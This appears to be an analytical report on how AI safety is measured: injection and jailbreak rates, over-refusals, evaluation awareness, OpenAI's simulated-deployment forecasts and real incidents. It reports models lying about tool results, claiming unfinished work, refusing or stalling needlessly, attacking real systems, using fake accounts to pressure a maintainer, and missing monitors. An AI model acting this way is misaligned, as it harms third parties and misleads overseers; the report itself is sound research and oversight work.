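The June results cover both capability and several safety behaviors in the same three models. The first two rows measure capability, so higher is better, while the rest are failure rates, so lower is better. All figures are percentages from Anthropic, measured without the extra safeguards.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Opus 4.8, May | Mythos 5, June |
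|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a working exploit for Firefox flaws | 70.8 | 8.8 | 88.4 |
| Known software flaws reproduced (CyberGym) | 83.1 | 78.1 | 83.8 |
| Coding injections, one attempt | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.45 |
| Coding scenarios broken, 200 attempts | 0 | 58 | 20 |
| Browser injections, one attempt | 5.9 | 31.5 | 29.7 |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Malicious computer tasks not refused | 6.3 | 18.3 | 14.3 |
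| Self-harm conversations handled badly | 30 | 39 | 46 |

Mythos 5 was the most capable of the three models but led on none of these safety measures. It wrote more working exploits than Mythos Preview, its direct predecessor. It also answered fewer harmful requests, but it refused fewer malicious computer tasks, and injections succeeded more often in both tests shown here, with five times the success rate in the browser. It improved on Mythos Preview in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where the attack success rate after 100 attempts fell from 6.1% to 4.8%.

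Compared with Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 improved in both capability and injection resistance. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode Diamond, Digital Applied reports scores of 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 29.3% for Fable 5. Task failures fell by a factor of only 1.2, while successful single-attempt coding injections fell by a factor of 15.6. Measured in percentage points, coding improved more, by 15.9 points compared with 6.6 for injection resistance. These figures can't give a yearly rate because they compare a smaller model with a larger one, and Anthropic released the two only 12 days apart.

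Results were again mixed in September. Anthropic tested how well versions of its models without the usual safety training could run a simulated campaign to suppress votes. The median score rose from 24.0 out of 32 for Mythos 5 to 29.5 for Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1. The normal versions refused this task. But the refusal rate on a wider set of malicious computer tasks stayed at 85.7% as capability rose.

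### Refusals and over-refusals

The table gives the rates of harmful answers and over-refusals as percentages. Anthropic measured the first three models in June and the other four in September, using single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. "Bare model" means access through the programming interface without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The app is Claude.ai, which supplies its own system prompt.

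| Model | Harmful answers, bare model | Over-refusals, bare model | Harmful answers, app | Over-refusals, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.40 | 1.71 | 0.91 |
| Mythos Preview | 4.14 | 0.01 | not offered | not offered |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54 | 0.35 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

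Without a system prompt, the rate of harmful answers doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, while over-refusals fell from 0.35% to zero. In this setting, the models seem to have become more willing to answer in general, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A change in the test probably doesn't explain this, because Fable 5's rates without a system prompt were identical in June and September.

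It is less clear how serious the extra failures are. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name a dose but explained how to inject more safely. The graders deliberately count such answers as harmful, even when the answers discourage drug use.

In the app, Fable 5.1 gave a third as many harmful answers as Opus 5 and also refused fewer harmless requests. The system prompt therefore accounts for much of the safety that ordinary users see, and a company that builds on the model without that prompt has to write its own.

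In another test, an agent receives 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of the runs, about the same as Mythos 5 (90.7%). Anthropic doesn't break this average down by request, so readers can't tell how often someone who keeps repeating a request would succeed.

The two error rates can also trade off in smaller models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

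### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did worse than some earlier models in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic has one model play a user in distress and measures how often the tested model responds appropriately throughout the conversation. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 74% of conversations, Mythos Preview in 70%, Opus 4.8 in 61%, Fable 5 in 58% and Mythos 5 in 54%. All five gave safe answers to single messages on the same subject more than 99% of the time, so a benchmark made up only of single messages would not have shown the decline.

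The margins of error are wide, at 14 points either way for Mythos 5, so the numbers alone don't establish a regression. But Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that some specific behaviors had gotten worse. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and more often gave users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned.

Before the launch, Anthropic changed the app's system prompt to address these behaviors, and Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of conversations in the app. The rate without a system prompt has since recovered only partly, if at all. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of conversations without a system prompt and 90% in the app, while Fable 5.1 did so in 60% and 94%.

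### How much effort it takes to break the safeguards

For the most dangerous requests, developers rely heavily on classifiers outside the model, and testers measure how long experts need to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before release. According to the institute's statement, which Anthropic reproduces, its testers got answers to single harmful queries within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task in full.

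The institute warns against comparing these hours with those for other models to infer a trend. The testing window was short, the institute's staff had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks, and the time they took does not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models.

Results from Anthropic's automated attacker are easier to compare across releases. The attacker has up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it can go back and try again after a refusal. Anthropic reports that it succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The elevenfold drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is much larger than the corresponding drops under Shade. It came from the new classifiers, since Mythos 5 without them complied with malicious coding requests slightly more often than Opus 4.8 did.

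Participants in a public competition had less success than the institute against similar safeguards around Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 1,000 hours, and got past the safeguards on two individual tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that unlocks most or all harmful tasks. But participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so the safeguards were easier to break than the number of attempts suggests.

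### The same model, measured twice

Anthropic ran several tests on Fable 5 or its twin, Mythos 5, in both June and September. Some of the results changed a great deal, even though the model had not.

| Failures of the same model | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Coding injections, one attempt | 0.45% | 9.70% |
| Computer-use injections, one attempt | 0.82% | 2.50% |
| Browser injections, one attempt | 29.7% | 6.04% |
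| Harmful answers in the app | 1.49% | 0.46% |

The fallback to Opus 4.8 explains the rise in coding. The browser test went from 129 environments to 110 and used a different set of attacks. For the app, Anthropic mentions only routine updates to the evaluation. Someone comparing a June result with a newer model's September result could mistake any of these changes for progress or decline, so it is safe to compare only models that were tested together.

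Errors can also affect the results. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" had used thinking because the default setting had changed. Anthropic published corrected figures in September.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effects on its behavior so far seem modest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects results from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs that awareness of a test influenced a model's choice. Such signs appeared in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

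As cheema points out, these percentages don't show the direction or size of the effect. If newer models behave better when they detect a test, their safety scores could improve while their behavior in real use stayed the same. An injection test is less affected if a model that detects the test must still find and ignore the hidden instruction, but nobody has measured how much less.

### What developers choose to publish

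Developers decide which tests to run and which results to release. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5, and complains that both companies describe tests without giving the results. Claude's long series of published results therefore exists partly because Anthropic is more open, and it can't be taken to represent the industry.

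Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is a partial check because it runs the same attacks against several companies' models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from any other company. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and 53%. The test conditions differed, since Anthropic's models ran with their standard blocking classifiers and Gray Swan tested the others as their companies offer them to the public. Even so, such wide gaps between frontier models suggest that resistance to injections depends heavily on what each developer trains and tests for, and doesn't simply increase with capability.

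## Rates and incidents in real use

Release tests use prompts that a developer chose, often because earlier models failed on them. These tests can't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because that depends on how often people send such prompts. Some recent evidence is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has measured how often four generations of its models misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have investigated incidents in which agents acted against real people and organizations.

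### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the rate of misbehavior before it releases a model:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
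2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

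Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to look up a price. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's answer, generate a new one with GPT-5.4, and check whether the new answer described a search that GPT-5.4 hadn't run.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their reasoning versions. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 categories of behavior, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards, but before looking at the real rates.

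Models rarely recognize these replays as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For six conventional test sets, the figure was 99% to 100%. Replays therefore reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates in 20 categories for each of three releases. Across these 60 forecasts, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

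The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds are common would also have done well. Assuming that every rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level worked about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation came closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

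Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, some of which they have since fixed. Their forecast for lying about tools was much more accurate, with a predicted rise from 65 to 198 cases per 100,000 and a real rate of 207.

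The study also checks conventional release tests against real use. OpenAI's system cards report how often a model fails on a set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two models. Results on the challenging prompts matched the direction of the change in seven of these cases, little better than chance, while the simulation's results matched it in 12.

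For example, GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 on none, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. No model failed any prompts about extremism, although the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between the same two models. A perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how fast a behavior is improving in real use.

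### Disallowed content from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

The table gives real rates per 100,000 replies for the nine kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues report for all four models.

The last column is an estimate of how the rate would have changed if people had kept having the same conversations. For each release, Williams and colleagues give simulated rates for the old and new models, apparently on the same conversations. Multiplying the three changes together gives the total change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

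| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change in real use | Change in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | down 2.7-fold | down 2.9-fold |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | down 2.2-fold | down 7.2-fold |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | down 1.5-fold | down 5.9-fold |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | up 1.6-fold | down 1.5-fold |
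| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | up 1.8-fold | up 1.2-fold |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | up 2.0-fold | up 1.2-fold |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | up 3.4-fold | up 2.1-fold |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | up 5.1-fold | up 1.3-fold |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | up, from very few cases | up 2.1-fold |

Help with violent and non-violent crime fell by slightly more than half from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The two releases were about seven months apart, roughly the time METR's 50% time horizon takes to double on its long-run trend, so on this rough comparison, refusals of criminal requests kept pace with capability. But six of the nine kinds of disallowed content became more common over the same period.

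The rates are measured across all replies, so they also depend on what people ask. If fewer people request help with a crime, the rate falls even if the model hasn't changed. Help with non-violent crime declined by about as much in simulation as in real use, which suggests that the real decline came from the models. Sexual content became less common in simulation but more common in real use.

In all nine rows, the models did worse in real use than in simulation. Users may have started making riskier requests, or the simulation may be too favorable to new models. Williams and colleagues find that their largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the simulation rather than from changes in what people asked. Some simulated rates are also based on very few replies. GPT-5.2's simulated rate for self-harm, for example, implies only about two in 200,000 conversations.

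Small changes in the real rates also mean little. A single model's rate often varied more from week to week than rates differed between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt and other settings during that time.

### Dishonesty in ordinary conversations

For the other categories, Williams and colleagues give exact rates in real use only for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, again per 100,000 replies. The table leaves out the category for remarks about being tested, which aren't misbehavior.

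| Behavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished work that it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
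| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Williams and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 misbehaves about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Of the 20 categories, nine had rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, while seven rose and four fell by more than that. The three most common failures stayed level or rose slightly. Invented tool results and calculator hacking both tripled, while needless requests for confirmation and false claims of background work fell by roughly half or more.

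The first eight rows add up to 954 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 1,131 for GPT-5.4. So about 1.1% of GPT-5.4's replies showed at least one of these behaviors, or fewer if some replies showed several. On MASK, which pressures models to lie, even the best of ten well-known models lied in more than a quarter of cases, so MASK failure rates are a poor guide to behavior in ordinary conversation.

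These counts depend on the model's written reasoning, which graders check for signs that the model had identified a statement as false. If a future model's reasoning no longer included those signs, the measured rate could fall without any gain in honesty, as in Google's accidental training run.

### Rare failures and missing conversations

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit could still occur almost 5,000 times per billion messages. The method therefore suits common, mostly minor failures, and OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe ones.

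The sample also leaves out much of the use where an agent could do serious damage. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own employees, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats. It includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who want help with something harmful may be more likely to opt out, in which case the real rates would be higher than the measured ones.

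OpenAI has tried the method on coding agents, using about 120,000 runs in which its employees worked with GPT-5.4. A newer model, GPT-5.5, redid the last part of each run. It couldn't safely act on live systems, so another language model simulated the results of its tool calls. A model asked to pick the real run out of a pair was right only about half the time. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This forecast doesn't measure real use, but it suggests that coding agents did not become better behaved with that release.

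Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can apply the method to public ones. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public data, they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

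### Seven runs out of how many?

The most serious known failures of this kind come from cybersecurity tests that accidentally or deliberately gave agents access to the real internet. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an organization's systems. In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth and assessed what the incidents implied about the models' alignment.

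In all four incidents, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the models attacked real systems to complete the task. Anthropic believes this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. It also found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents.

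The four incidents comprised seven runs because one model attacked the same target in four of them. Calculating a rate requires choosing a denominator.

| Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven runs | about 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 1 in 69 million |
| The six runs in the first three incidents | about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access | 1 in 24,000 |
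| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | attempts at a simulated replica of its incident | about 4 in 5 |

The first rate is extremely low because it includes millions of runs in which the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anything, while the last is extremely high because it applies to one unusual situation that had already produced an attack. Both can be correct, so a developer could make the same events look negligible or alarming by choosing which one to report. Measuring a trend requires the same denominator for every model, and that denominator should include only runs in which the failure was possible.

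The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so the company didn't find a January incident until August. Its July disclosure came nine days after OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Disclosures rose sharply in the summer of 2026, partly because companies were looking harder.

Monitoring can miss incidents too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. If newer models produce more convincing justifications, the number of detected incidents could fall even as the actual number rises.

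A single incident is also weak evidence of what a model usually does. In one of the four, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the recorded outcome may have been lucky.

### Rerunning incidents with newer models

Researchers can rebuild the situation behind an incident, run several models through it many times, and compare how often each acts harmfully. In Anthropic's simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released one and three months later, did so in roughly 30%.

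This probably overstates the usual pace of improvement, because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. Anthropic describes it as an outlier on tests of recklessness and of biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Biased reasoning has generally declined across Claude models, and Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may be the reason. Mythos 5 was an exception, and Anthropic's tests before its release did not reveal misbehavior this severe.

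AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

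The institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, across 10 runs in total. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

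There were 16 actions per 100 runs, and they occurred in 8% of all runs and 21% of Mythos 5's runs. The 21% figure is imprecise, since nine out of 43 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 36%. The one other run with an action gives no usable rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the remaining 79 runs were presumably divided among several models.

AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said that doing so would harm real people when asked directly. It often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar behavior in other companies' models, though less prominently. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

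XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. The replays can't easily settle this, because a model that believes a situation isn't real may behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. They might attack less often in a real system, but Mythos 5 also claimed to be in a simulation during the real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating an attack in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it knows the situation is simulated.

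Not every developer's models have improved as Claude models have. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both can be true, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still commit one serious kind of violation more often.

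### Fewer failures per action, more failures in total

Even a correctly measured fall in the failure rate doesn't mean less harm, because people also use agents more and give them longer tasks. The figures below are invented.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1 million | 3 million | up 3-fold |
| Actions per task | 20 | 100 | up 5-fold |
| Violations per action | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | down 4-fold |
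| Violations per task | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 | up 1.25-fold |
| Total violations | 200 | 750 | up 3.75-fold |

The agent in this example has become four times as reliable per action, but a typical task now involves five times as many actions, so a customer who hands it one faces a slightly higher risk of a violation. Agents took 15 times as many actions in the second year, so the total number of violations across society was almost four times as high. The rate per action would have had to fall 15-fold to keep that total constant.

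The right measure depends on the question. The number of violations per action in comparable situations shows whether the models themselves are improving. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs the rate per task. A regulator or insurer also needs the total number of violations and the damage each one does. If agents gain access to more valuable accounts and systems, total harm can grow faster than the number of violations.

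The opposite mistake is to treat a rising total as proof that models are getting worse. In the example, incidents almost quadruple even though the agents break rules less often per action. The agents also do far more work, so violations per hour of work may have fallen.

As people delegate longer tasks, the violation rate per action has to fall to keep the risk per task constant. AISI finds that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If the tasks people actually delegate doubled in length every four months, the violation rate per action would have to fall eightfold each year. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replica was faster than that, but it covers one scenario and starts from an unusually reckless model. OpenAI's rates of dishonesty in real use mostly held steady or rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, well short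 of the decline required.

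## Estimating failures too rare to observe

OpenAI's replays of real conversations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. To find how often such a failure occurs, researchers need either an enormous number of trials or a way to infer the rate from something more common.

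### What a clean test shows

If a model fails with a small probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without failing is about exp(−*pn*). This is below 5% when *pn* exceeds ln 20, which is about 3.

A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million trials in total.

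Measuring progress takes far more trials, because the tester has to see enough failures to estimate how often they occur. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% takes 10 million samples. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 46 failures from the old model. If the old model fails once in a million trials, that means about 46 million trials of each model.

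Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't rule out failures on other prompts. If a tester samples 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts and sees no failures, as many as 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind could still produce a failure every time, because the three million answers cover only 3,000 prompts.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful, so two refusals look the same even if one query was much more likely to produce a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, on a small set of queries. It then forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

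They first turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution. At its upper end, the chance that a score exceeds *x* is

1 − exp(−exp(−(*x* − *c*)/*d*)) ≈ exp(−(*x* − *c*)/*d*)

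where *c* and *d* are constants. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the chance equal to 1/*n* and taking logarithms gives −log *n* = −(*Q*(*n*) − *c*)/*d*, and therefore

*Q*(*n*) = *c* + *d* log *n*

The top score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it. (The equation printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the constant term.)

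Every tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the original probability. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries start at a probability of one in a million and the riskiest 0.1% start at one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* falls from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third, so the method predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Expected failure probability of the riskiest |
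|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

In the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

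The Gumbel method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to −log *p* for all the queries, did so in 72%. (Biroli instead assumes that *p* itself is log-normal.) The Gumbel method usually errs on the high side, which is better for safety.

In most of these tests, the researchers used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword. In cases where no query in the small set had a failure probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

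### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Plain sampling needs many outputs to measure a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, even for a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell and colleagues, uses importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures common, counts them, and corrects the estimate for their increased frequency.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model writes answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that a deliberately unsafe copy writes it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The real model's failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves that sum unchanged but turns it into an average over the unsafe copy's answers, which the tester can estimate from *k* samples:

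failure rate ≈ (1/*k*) × sum of [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*)

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy gives one half the time. In 500 samples, the copy produces about 250 harmful answers. Each is on average 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model, so the estimated rate is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

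Angell and colleagues build the unsafe copy by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The copy must stay close to the original. If it almost never writes a harmful answer that the original does write, the sample will usually miss that answer and the estimate will usually be too low. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, and can also let the original finish an answer that the copy began. An automatic search picks the settings.

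On small open models, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence for its accuracy is weak below that rate, because the researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per query, in which a 1-in-10,000 failure appears about once. They also report much lower rates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which plain sampling couldn't confirm.

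### Choosing prompts where failures are likely

A tester can apply the same correction to prompts. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on particular values. On one problem, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. After each round, the researchers sampled more heavily from values that had caused failures, then reweighted the results. For one model and problem, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many answers to reach the same precision.

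On another problem, with a majority vote of 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. Both would score above 99.9% on an ordinary benchmark, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often.

This version requires only a known probability of drawing each prompt, not access to the model's internals. That probability is easy to know for generated mathematics problems. For real use, a company can sample from its own logs. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, does this every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company samples items more often if they have many views or a high risk score, and corrects for this afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest something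 similar for future versions of OpenAI's simulations. This approach would help least with failures that receive low risk scores, because the sample would contain few of them.

### When the model's internals are closed

Outsiders can't build an unsafe copy of a model whose weights are secret. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, they proceed as follows:

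1. They send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of these sets a threshold that about 10% of prompts reach.
2. They make small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce 900 more, accepting a change only if the answer still reaches the threshold.
3. They repeat this with higher thresholds until they reach 20,000 tokens, then multiply the fractions together.

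For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate from 3,700 answers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. Plain sampling of 3,700 answers would have produced about one such case.

The method needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure. Answer length and repetitiveness, the two behaviors in the study, both provide one. A refusal may not show how close the model came to complying, so applying the method to harmful requests would require a grader that can rank refusals.

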